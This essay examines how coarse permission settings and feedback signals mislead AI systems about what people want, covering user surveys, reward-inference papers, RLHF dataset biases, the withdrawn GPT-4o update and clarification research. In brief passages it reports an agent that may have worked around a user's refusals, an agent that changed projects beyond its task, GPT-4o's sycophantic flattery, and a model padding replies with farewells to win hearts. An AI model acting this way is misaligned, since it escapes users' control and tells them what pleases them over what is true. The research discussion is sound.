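Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, and the tester study suggests that some of them are too generous.

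Three-quarters of respondents said they look more closely when the agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when the request is unexpected. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access. But 61.7% said they would never grant access to sensitive data, 58.9% said the same about email or other personal information, and 56.1% said they would never let the agent act as the computer's administrator.

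These answers fit poorly with a single switch, or even a switch for each tool. Practitioners distinguished between reading and writing, between one folder and the whole computer, and between actions they could and couldn't undo. Most (67.3%) were also less likely to approve an action that didn't fit the task, and more than half (56.1%) wanted finer controls over permissions or resources. The participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so they may care about permissions more than most developers do. People may also ask for finer controls and then not use them, like the Wharton students who rarely adjusted the values of course pairs.

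Finer permissions wouldn't solve every problem the interviewees described. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others as well. The agent had stayed within its permission but gone beyond its task. A permission for only that project would have prevented this, but the user would have needed a new permission for each piece of work.

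The "deny" button was also coarse. Another interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while fixing a bug. Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was now respecting the refusals or working around them. Clicking "deny" can mean "don't run this command" or "don't do this by any route", and the button records both the same way. An agent that assumes the first meaning will look for another way to get the same result, which is helpful if the user only disliked the command but alarming if they objected to the result.

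Repeated approvals are just as ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that they may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline, so a tool shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user wants the same decision every time. One interviewee with three hours to deliver some work said they would read nothing, so the log would show a long series of approvals for requests they hadn't read.

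## What can an AI wrongly learn from a coarse choice?

Settings and approvals are also evidence of what people want. A company may use them to pick defaults for a new feature, and an AI system may use them to guess its user's preferences in cases that no setting covers. What the system learns from a choice depends on what it assumes the person could have chosen instead.

### How systems infer wishes from choices

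Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a single model for learning from many kinds of behaviour, such as comparing two options, giving an instruction or switching a robot off. The model treats each of these as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people usually pick good options but sometimes don't. The chance that a person picks option *c* is:

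P(*c*) = exp(β · r(*c*)) / Σ exp(β · r(*c*′))

Here r(*c*) is how much the person values what option *c* leads to. The sum runs over the *choice set*, which is all the options the person actually had. The number β describes how reliably people choose the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they nearly always choose the best one.

To learn from a choice, the system uses the formula in reverse, through Bayes' rule. It lists the things the person might want and gives each a starting probability. It then multiplies each probability by the chance that someone who wanted that thing would have made this choice, and rescales the results to add up to one.

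The user from the earlier example values calendar access at +2 and message access at −1. With a single switch for both permissions, "on" is worth 1 to them and "off" is worth 0, so at β = 1 the formula gives a 73% chance that they choose "on". With separate switches, they could also grant calendar access alone, which is worth 2, and the chance that they grant both permissions falls to 24%.

Often nobody has recorded what options a person had, so the system has to guess them. Jeon and colleagues give the instruction "Do not go into the water" as an example. A robot that stands still obeys it, but someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. That reasoning depends on what else the person might have said. Jeon and colleagues warn that relying on an unseen set of options is risky, because the system may guess the options wrong.

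### What a system can conclude from "on"

Suppose users always choose correctly, and the system starts by giving each of the four kinds of users a probability of 1/4. Three of the four would turn the single switch on, so when the system detects that it is on, each of those three has a probability of 1/3. Two of the three want message access. A system that accounts for there being only one switch should therefore raise the probability that this user wants their messages read from 1/2 to 2/3.

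Now suppose the system assumes that the user had a separate switch for each permission. Only someone who wanted both permissions would then grant both, so the system infers with certainty that the user wants their messages read. This inference is wrong for a third of the people who turned on the single switch.

The table shows what happens when the system allows for mistakes.

| Assumed reliability of users | Probability that messages are welcome, if the system knows the menu | Probability if it assumes separate switches |
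|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 67% | 77% |
| β = 3 | 67% | 95% |
| No mistakes | 67% | 100% |

The mistaken system does worse the more reliable it assumes people are. A careful user would rarely grant an unwanted permission by accident, so the system treats each granted permission as stronger evidence that the user wanted it.

A system that accounts for a menu's coarseness learns less from a choice and stays unsure, but one that overlooks it forms false beliefs, which more data can strengthen. For example, if the mistaken system assumes β = 1 and treats each of five days with the switch on as a new choice, its confidence rises from 77% to 99.7%.

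Uncertainty is useful because it gives the system a reason to ask. Reading the messages of everyone who turned the switch on has an average value of 1 per user. Asking them first would raise that to 4/3 if asking took no effort, but the mistaken system calculates no benefit from asking.

An AI can also withhold help that people want. If a welcome permission is worth +1 and an unwelcome one −2, three of the four kinds of users leave the single switch off, even though one of those three would like help with messages. A system that assumes each permission has its own switch concludes that none of the three wants that help.

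A system can be wrong, in ordinary ways, about which options a user was choosing between. A database might store a single switch for calendar and message access as two entries, "calendar: allowed" and "messages: allowed", and a model that later learns from the database couldn't tell that one tap set both. Users also overlook options. Someone who never noticed the toggle for approximate location on iOS looks the same in the record as someone who wanted to share their precise location.

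### Which mistakes about the menu do the most harm?

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan describe a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts in flashy packaging and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

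The researchers sorted such errors by whether the best option was actually available to the person, and by how the set of options the robot assumed differed from the real set. They left out cases where the person picks an option outside the assumed set, since the robot can then detect the error and fall back on safe behaviour.

The researchers tested five kinds of error in four simulated 20-by-20 grids, each containing lava and a goal. A simulated person showed the robot the best route on their own menu. The robot inferred from this route how the person felt about lava and about taking longer, once using the right menu and once using the wrong one. The researchers then measured how much value the robot lost by acting on what it inferred using the wrong menu. Each average covers 24 cases.

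| Best option | Robot's assumed menu | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| On both menus | Too short | 0.04 |
| On both menus | Too long | −0.04 |
| On both menus | Lacks some real options and adds false ones | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's menu | Too long | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's menu | Lacks some real options and adds false ones | 2.059 |

A negative loss means the robot did slightly better with the wrong menu. The median loss was zero for every kind of error, so the mistaken belief often did not worsen the robot's performance.

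The 0.04 and −0.04 in the table cancel exactly because swapping the real menu with the assumed one turns a loss into an equal gain. This has been proved for cases where the person would make the same choice from either menu. The average loss is then zero if both versions are equally likely, though individual users can still lose.

A few extreme cases produced most of the average loss of 2.059, and the worst lost 24.7. Such cases arise when the person's choice is the worst option on the robot's menu. In one example, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and showed the robot the one with slightly less. The robot's menu contained that route and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the route the person had rejected. The robot inferred that the person wanted long routes with plenty of lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

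An office worker could face the same problem with an AI assistant. Suppose their employer offers two modes, one that reads all their messages and one that also uses the messages for training. The worker dislikes both and picks the first because it is less intrusive. If the system assumes that the options were "all messages", "work messages only" and "none", it will conclude that the worker wants it to read as much as possible.

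The single switch for calendar and messages is a milder case. A system that assumes separate switches still includes the user's real alternative, "off", among the options it considers. It correctly infers that the calendar user wants help with their calendar and is wrong only about their messages.

The researchers also tried a more realistic bias, in which the person considered only routes that ended at the goal. In that grid, a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal would have been better, but the robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected it, and lost 0.666 as a result.

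Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards assuming a longer menu, since that makes the most harmful kind of error less likely. This seems sensible for a robot that can't know which options a person considered, but it is poor advice for a settings page, where the mistake is assuming options the person didn't have, and where the maker can store the real menu with each choice. The researchers drew most of the menus at random, so we can't use their averages to estimate how often each error would happen in a real product.

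### What a preference between two answers bundles

Companies also train AI models on people's choices. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. The company then trains the AI to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard reward model uses the formula above with two options.

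People comparing two answers can see both, but they have to choose one as a whole, including its facts, tone, length and agreement with the user. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) illustrates the difficulty of inferring the reason for a choice with the example of a student who chose Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student chose Brown for its small classes, not because it comes first alphabetically. A standard reward model starts out treating all such differences as equally plausible reasons.

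A settings switch always bundles the same permissions, but the thousands of answer pairs in training data combine qualities in different ways. If some accurate answers are warm and others are cold, a reward model can estimate how much accuracy and warmth each matter on average. It can't do this when two qualities nearly always appear together.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven feedback datasets and found that in one, Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to be chosen, after allowing for length. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the sustainability advice was irrelevant to what people had asked. The raters were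 probably rejecting the irrelevance, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid sustainability even where it is relevant.

Pooling many people's choices also hides minority preferences. In the same dataset, answers written in paragraphs instead of bullet points were 48 points less likely to win, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs. Developers often mix such datasets in training, even though the preferences in them sometimes conflict. Users of LMArena, a site where people vote between AI answers, liked an informal tone, while participants in another dataset, PRISM, disliked it.

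The strongest pattern in the LMArena votes was that refusals were 31 points less likely to win. Many of the losing answers had correctly refused a toxic request. A reward model trained on these votes scored 8.9% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the 1,000 votes that showed the pattern most strongly, it scored 46.2%, with no loss on other tests. The reversal did more than correct misread votes, because many voters may really have preferred the unsafe answer, and the researchers decided that those preferences shouldn't count.

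People's stated priorities don't fully explain their ratings either. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 PRISM participants who first said how much seven qualities, such as factual accuracy and creativity, mattered to them, and then rated answers from 21 models. Length, formatting and the wording of refusals, which the survey hadn't asked about, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the seven qualities did. Still, people who prioritised a quality tended to favour models that others saw as strong on it. The text measures may have missed what people meant by words like "factual".

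### Thumbs, hearts and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

The options a person is choosing between are less obvious with a thumbs-up than with a comparison. Jeon and colleagues treat praise and punishment as a comparison with what the person expected, citing evidence that people reward robots this way. On this reading, a thumbs-up means the answer was at least as good as the user expected, but the system can't observe what the user expected. Users can also skip the rating, and most of them do.

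In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, or eager to please. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

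The checks before release had the same weakness as the training signal. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. The users seemed to like it, but these measures don't separate agreement from usefulness, so OpenAI couldn't tell which of the two they were responding to. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases even when user tests look good.

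OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the problem came from the ratings. The company says only that each change may have played a part, and it gives no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. Even if OpenAI had interpreted the ratings better, every user would still have had the same default personality. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

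In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained three versions of a model that differed only in how much weight they gave to "Love" reactions, the hearts that users put on about 0.1% of messages from the Meta AI chatbot. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the version with a small weight received 9.7% more of them and the version with a larger weight received 28% more. The model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and its tone became more "bubbly". These scores came from other reward models, so they are only indirect evidence that the answers got worse.

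When training put too much weight on hearts, the model started adding lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart to end a conversation on a warm note, so hearts and farewells tend to occur together, and the model learned to produce farewells.

Yet the reward model predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the number of hearts. A system can therefore predict people's choices well and still be wrong about what they want. Han and colleagues recognise this and advise against using the heart score without separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

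### Does rating the parts help?

People can give separate feedback on different parts of an answer by marking what they like or dislike. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had four people compare pairs of long answers, highlight good and bad passages, and tick reasons for each. They marked an average of about five passages per answer. The full task took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing the better answer.

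The researchers then had a small language model rewrite the disliked passages, and trained it to prefer each new version to the one before. In comparisons judged by people, the model earned an Elo rating (a score based on head-to-head results) of 1634, against 1465 for a model trained on plain choices between answers. On the usual scale, that gap means winning about 73% of the time, though the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 4 to 247 points. The rewriting may account for some of the gain, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of finer feedback.

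Marking passages added little work for the paid annotators, who had to read a difficult question and two long answers anyway. This may not be true for ordinary users. Someone who normally taps a thumbs-up in a second would be taking on a much bigger task.

Wojtowicz and colleagues instead let people correct the system's guesses about why they made their choices. Their 899 participants each made 20 choices, either between actions in moral dilemmas or between films. About two-thirds of them saw three guesses after each choice, such as that they like films with emotional depth. Some could only accept or remove a guess, while others could adjust it on a five-step scale.

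On the dilemmas, removing wrong guesses improved predictions of participants' other choices by 4.5 percentage points over using the choices alone, and adjusting the guesses improved them by 2.3 points. On films, adjusting improved predictions by 2.6 points, but removing made no reliable difference. Corrections helped most when the system had seen few choices. Participants always preferred the profiles built with their corrections, even in the one case where the corrections hadn't improved the predictions.

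A simpler change is to tell annotators which qualities to look for. In an experiment from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), plain human labels improved a reward model's score by 0.4 points. The improvement was 1.1 points when annotators also saw notes on the task and the desired qualities. This is weak evidence, because the sets of examples used for the comparison already differed by up to 0.6 points.

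Few large datasets contain human ratings of individual attributes. According to *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the scores in large datasets such as UltraFeedback, which has 240,000 examples, come mainly from GPT models, and a reward model trained on these scores can inherit those models' biases.

People also disagree when asked narrower questions. In MultiPref, a dataset with repeated human judgements, *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that annotators took opposite sides in 45.6% of cases for overall preference and 42.8% for helpfulness alone. "Helpfulness" may itself combine several qualities, or people may want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often reflect no real preference. In those cases, asking for more ratings only produces more answers that people made up on the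 spot.

### When the objective leaves something out

A list of attributes can also mislead a system about any attribute not listed. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* gives the example of someone who prefers a mushroom for its colour and shape, which may imply that they don't care about its weight. A system can safely conclude this only if the person could have mentioned weight.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system whose objective covers only some of the things a person cares about. The person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. These attributes depend on shared, limited resources, such as money or attention, so the system eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

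Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the service starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total rises to 20, when all four are at 5. If the system keeps shifting them, revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each while the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to about 14. Anyone who checked the results halfway would have thought the objective was working.

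Under the general theorem's assumptions, the total eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the objective covers and however the system pursues it. One assumption is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. In the example above, the attributes cannot fall below zero, so the loss is limited.

Another assumption is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. More precisely, for any given level of value, the possible states worth at least that much must form a closed and bounded set. This can hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less value for the resources it uses than the one before.

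The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes and that the system pursues it as far as possible. This is closer to a company that keeps training an assistant for high ratings when users can't judge something important as they rate it, such as whether the advice will turn out well. It doesn't describe an assistant that answers one question and stops.

An objective can also go wrong by including something that people value only as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a constructed case in which a system gets a large reward for reaching a goal and a small one for an intermediate step. Reaching the goal is always followed by a long period with little reward, so the system gets more reward on average by staying at the intermediate step. A system could make the same kind of mistake with a bundled switch if it treated access to messages as something the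 user values, when they only put up with it to get help with their calendar.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is for the system to keep every omitted attribute at its current level, so that any improvement in a suitably chosen objective is a real improvement. This is hard when nobody has a full list of what was omitted. The second is for people to revise the objective regularly so that it always covers what matters most at the time. The researchers proved that such revisions can guarantee improvement as long as the system doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to respond. OpenAI noticed the problem with GPT-4o and began to withdraw the update within days. A user who sets a permission once and never revisits it gives the system no such correction.

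## Can language, questions or prediction replace more settings?

A system doesn't need another switch to find out whether a user wants their messages read. The user can write down what they want, the system can ask, or it can guess from the user's earlier decisions. All three methods can convey policies that a settings page has no option for. But they also rely on a model to turn what the user communicates into what the system does, and that model can be wrong.

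### What written instructions leave out

A sentence can state a condition that no switch covers, such as "read my messages only when I ask about a delivery". But people write down only some of what they want and rely on the reader to fill in the rest. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who specifies a travel assistant's task and tone but never mentions visas. The assistant may then warn some travellers about entry rules and not others.

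To measure how well models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out, the researchers collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators thought it important. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of a task's 20 requirements and checked whether the answers also met the other ten.

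In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but only 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather. People therefore most need to write down conditional requirements, which they are also most likely to forget because they haven't met the situations involved yet. Developers often wrote down requirements that models would have met anyway. Models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts without being told.

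A model that correctly guesses what a user wants may also stop doing so after an update. After model updates, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce answers that were easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for them. A user who had always received such answers would have had no reason to request them.

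Writing down every requirement makes a model more likely to miss any given one. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When a prompt contained 19, GPT-4o met each one 85% of the time on average, so a typical answer missed about three. Some requirements conflicted, but models also missed many that didn't. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably handle long lists better. But even a more capable model has no way to determine what the writer wanted in a case the writer never considered.

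OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, and says models need judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. A model that uses such judgement can infer that the airline in the earlier example probably didn't mean to stop its assistant from saying whether it is raining. But it can also wrongly set aside an instruction that the writer meant literally.

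### Buttons, keywords and sentences

People don't always choose to write when they can. In *Pilot*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2026) built a tool for controlling what appears in a feed on the social network Bluesky. Seven people tried an early version, and ten then compared three versions of a later one.

The simplest version had buttons on each post for seeing more or less of the same. The second added keyword and author filters, a box for requests in ordinary language, and an editable list of preferences. The third added filters based on a post's meaning, clickable topics within each post, numerical weights, and explanations of each preference's effect.

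| Control | What a participant wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Button on a post | Fewer posts in a language they couldn't read | The system concluded that they disliked art and design |
| Keyword filter | Less of one kind of food content | The filter removed every post containing the word and emptied the feed |
| Request in ordinary language | Academic papers | The system proposed the keyword "academic" |

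Eight of the ten participants pressed a button at least once for a reason that had nothing to do with the post's topic. The button recorded their verdict but not the reason. Keywords let people give a reason, but only if the posts they had in mind shared a word. One participant wanted opinion articles, which rarely contain a word that identifies them as opinion.

The clickable topics worked better for many people and required no writing. One post had both "Elon Musk" and "podcasts" as topics, and a participant who wanted less of one and more of the other could say so.

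When the ten participants had the full set of controls, nine used the buttons and only four wrote a request. Participants disagreed about when written requests were most useful. Three started with them because they found it hard to think of keywords, while another three saved them for wishes that keywords couldn't capture.

Six participants wanted more variety or balance in their feed, and no control could give them that. They could have typed it into the request box, but Pilot turned every request into filters and weights for particular kinds of content, which don't describe the mix as a whole. A text box that accepts any sentence doesn't help people express a preference if the rules behind it can't represent that preference.

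The study was small, most participants worked or studied in science and technology, and everyone began with the simplest version. It can show how these controls fail but not how often they would fail for ordinary users.

A larger survey also suggests that few people want complete freedom to write the rules. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, asked 109 people about *system prompts*, the standing instructions that developers give a model and that take precedence over what users type. Of the respondents, 89% wanted to know at least something about these instructions and 79% wanted some influence over them, but only 8% wanted to edit them without restriction. More people would rather set preferences (20%), choose from presets (15%) or have the system adapt automatically (14%).

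The survey was about the developer's instructions, which may include safety rules, so it doesn't show that people dislike writing their own. It does point to another weakness of written instructions. A user who asks for blunt answers and gets gentle ones can't tell whether the model misinterpreted the request or a hidden instruction overrode it.

### When is a question worth asking?

Questions can fill the gaps in an instruction, but each one takes up some of the user's time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule from decision theory to this problem. The value of a question is:

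Value of asking = expected value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The system subtracts a penalty for the user's effort from this value and asks the question with the highest result. It stops asking and acts when no question has a positive result.

In the two-permission example, asking users who had turned on the single switch whether the system could read their messages raised the average value from 1 to 4/3. Asking therefore adds 1/3, and the system should do it only if the burden of answering is smaller than that.

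The value of a question that settles a single choice is the probability that the system's best guess is wrong multiplied by the loss from a wrong guess. For example, an assistant might ask such a question before booking a flight to London.

| Question | Chance the best guess is wrong | Loss if wrong | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window or aisle seat? | 50% | $2 | $1 |
| Heathrow or Gatwick? | 20% | $60 | $12 |
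| Did you mean this Friday? | 2% | $400 | $8 |

If each answer takes $3 worth of the user's attention, the assistant should ask about the airport and the date. An assistant that asks whenever it is less than 75% sure would ask only about the seat. Dong and colleagues criticise such thresholds because they ignore what is at stake. They tested their rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, with several penalties per question. The rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

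The rule depends on accurate estimates. In these tests, a language model supplied the probabilities, and if the model were overconfident, the rule would rarely favor asking a question. The calculation also looks only one question ahead, so it gives no value to a question that becomes useful only after the user has answered another. The researchers set the penalty for each question themselves, whereas a real assistant would have to estimate it for its own user.

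### Do AI systems ask the right questions?

Telling a model to ask when it is unsure isn't enough to make it ask well. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models often settle on one reading of an unclear request and give a confident wrong answer. When prompted to ask for clarification, the models either did so for every request or asked vague questions that didn't bring out the missing information.

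Training works better. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model to ask people about the pictures they wanted. They took very detailed image descriptions, removed some of the details, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The model could question a simulated user who knew the full description but answered only what it asked. The model's reward was the share of the missing details it recovered. Some simulated users ran out of patience, so the model had to learn which questions to ask first.

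Suppose someone asks an AI system for a picture of a family having breakfast. The system could ask what wood the table is made of or what food is on it. Either answer would resolve something unclear, but the value of each question depends on the picture's purpose. The wood matters a lot if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, while the food might matter more in other pictures.

The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. Compared with the same model before training, the trained model helped people produce images closer to a reference image, with fewer questions and in less time. This is good evidence that a system can reduce both errors and effort by choosing better questions. But participants could consult the reference image, so they always knew the right answer. People who are still deciding what they want may find the same questions harder to answer.

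In software tasks, extra questions often achieve little. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only about things that affect the task and that users are likely to know. It solved 36.8% of a set of unclear coding tasks, about the same as GPT-5, but asked an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Performance often levelled off or fell with more questions, partly because irrelevant answers distracted the coding agent. The tests used simulated users.

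But asking less is not always better. *LHAW* (2026) compared how much several agents gained from each question. On a set of office tasks, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question and asked for help in only 18% of its attempts. On a set of coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked the most and gained the most, raising its success rate by 22 percentage points to 91%. An agent may have a high gain per question because it asks only the most obviously useful questions. Under the rule above, an agent should keep asking as long as the next answer is worth the user's effort, even if this lowers its average gain per question.

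### Asking people who don't know yet

Some people can't say what they want until they see an alternative. In *Elicitive User Interfaces*, Kim, Xia and colleagues (2026) showed ten people AI-generated interfaces, such as an event planner with a pie chart of the budget, and asked what they would change. The participants made 332 requests. One person wanted more detail in the chart, another wanted a plain list instead, and a third saw no need for the chart. Some said it hadn't occurred to them that they could change a polished design because it looked finished, so an assistant that waits for complaints would have treated them as satisfied.

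In a second study, with 12 people, reactions to being asked varied more from person to person than from task to task. The researchers suggest that a system adjust how often and how insistently it asks to suit each user. In terms of the rule above, the burden of a question depends on who answers it. The researchers also followed three people for three days and found that their preferences about being asked became clearer, but three people are too few to show that a system could learn such preferences reliably.

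In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) designed a system for people who are bored with their social media feed but don't know what they want instead. After the user has browsed for a while, the system points out a pattern in the feed, for example that three-quarters of it is about food and fashion. It then offers three or four options to click, asks at most one further question, and gradually mixes in new content.

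In a laboratory study with 28 people, users of this system typed a median of zero characters, compared with 73 for users of a chatbot that waited for them to speak first. They also explored more kinds of content (7.4 categories against 4.1) and rated their discoveries more highly, though exploring more doesn't necessarily mean they found what they wanted.

The clickable options are a new menu, written by a model. If none of them fits, a user may pick the nearest one, just as they would on a settings page. This system reduces that risk by also offering a text box. It also has the exact list of options it offered, so it doesn't have to infer the alternatives when it interprets a click.

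### Predicting what a user would allow

An assistant that could predict its user's answers wouldn't have to ask. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 200 people in the United States. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and decided whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as their passport details with a travel service. They could choose to always share, never share, share this time but be asked again, or refuse this time but be asked again.

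The researchers' predictor combined a language model, which read a short description of the user and their earlier decisions, with a recommendation system, which added what people with similar histories had chosen.

| Information about the user's earlier decisions | Requests the predictor decided | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All | 66.9% |
| From 1 to 4 tasks | All | 77.7% |
| From 4 to 16 tasks | All | 85.1% |
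| From 4 to 16 tasks | The 25.9% it was most confident about | 94.4% |

A history of one to four tasks raised the predictor's accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, but from a low starting point. People had allowed 69% of the requests in the test, so a system that allowed every request would have been right more often than the predictor with no history. That system would also have granted every request that people had refused, while the predictor with no history wrongly granted about 31% of them.

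At 94.4% accuracy, the assistant would decide about 26 of every 100 requests, get one or two of those wrong, and leave the other 74 to the user. If it decided all 100, it would get about 15 wrong.

The test also excluded every case in which people had asked to be consulted again. On average, participants chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so more than half of their answers were of this kind. If a person says "yes, but ask me next time", an assistant that correctly predicts the next yes and proceeds without asking still violates the policy that person stated.

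Accuracy was lowest for data that people disagreed about. The predictor was far more accurate for fitness goals and hobbies than for payment details, where it was right 59.1% of the time, mostly because it refused requests that people would have allowed. It also did badly with people whose own choices varied, scoring 49% for one user who shared freely in some areas of life but not in others. A single default for everyone also works worst in these cases, so prediction is least helpful for the decisions that bundled settings distort most.

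A predictor can also learn people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed some piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. If an assistant learned from those decisions, it would keep sharing data that tasks didn't need.

### Comparing schedules instead of scoring courses

A system can also use predictions to correct a form that people have filled in badly. Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues (2022) proposed this in *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* for Wharton's course system, where students made errors when giving courses numerical values. Students would still complete the same form. The system would then train a small neural network for each student to predict how much they would value any schedule, and ask them to choose between two schedules. After each answer, it would retrain the network, which takes less than a second, and pick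 the next pair.

The system asks fewer questions by keeping a sorted list of the schedules a student has already compared. If seven schedules are in order, three comparisons are enough to place an eighth. The student compares it first with the middle schedule, then with the middle one of the remaining three, and then with the one that is left. Students can skip the comparisons, in which case the system treats them as before.

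In simulations, ten comparisons per student raised the average value of students' schedules by 7–11% and the value for the worst-off student by 17–29%. Even one comparison helped. The researchers set the simulated students' mistakes to match those in Budish and Kessler's experiment, which makes the results more credible than invented error rates would. But no real students took part, and real students might stop after two or three comparisons.

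Comparisons can in principle also make up for some of the form's coarseness. Students can't use the form to request a class every day from Monday to Thursday, but they can choose a schedule that has this over one that doesn't. The network would still have to infer this preference from a handful of choices.

### Language models that answer for people

In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), each student writes one description of what they want, such as morning laboratory sessions or classes packed together to free up a day. A language model then uses the description to compare pairs of schedules in the student's place. It can make any number of comparisons without tiring the student.

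In simulations, this raised the value of students' schedules by 19.3% over the form alone. Twenty comparisons answered by the students themselves raised it by 14.2%. The language model chose the schedule the student would have preferred at least 71% of the time, and the training method works despite some errors, provided the model is right more than half the time.

However, the students were simulated, and another language model wrote their descriptions from the numbers that defined their true preferences. Real students don't have such numbers, and they can't describe a preference they haven't thought about. The method still worked with shorter and less accurate descriptions, which partly addresses this problem. The simulation also gave every course unlimited seats, so it tested how well the system learned preferences, not how well it allocated scarce places. The study doesn't show that one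 paragraph from a real student is more useful than twenty real answers.

Language models can act for bidders in a similar way. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that represents each bidder in an auction of many items and learns what the bidder wants by talking to them. In the researchers' test environment, their best design reached nearly efficient outcomes with a fifth of the questions that an older method needed.

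This could get around one of the limits Nisan found. A bidder who wants any ten of twenty items can tell a language model so in one sentence instead of entering a huge number of bids. The model must still work out what that sentence implies for each combination that matters in the auction, and the bidder now depends on it to do so correctly.

### Does the distortion just move?

Someone who sees a single switch for their calendar and messages can tell that they cannot share one without the other. If a model instead interprets "help me plan my week" as permission to read messages, the person may never find out. Replacing settings with language, questions or prediction may therefore move the distortion from the menu into the system's interpretation, where it is harder to notice. For example, when Anthropic's automatic reviewer failed, it had usually misjudged what the user had agreed to.

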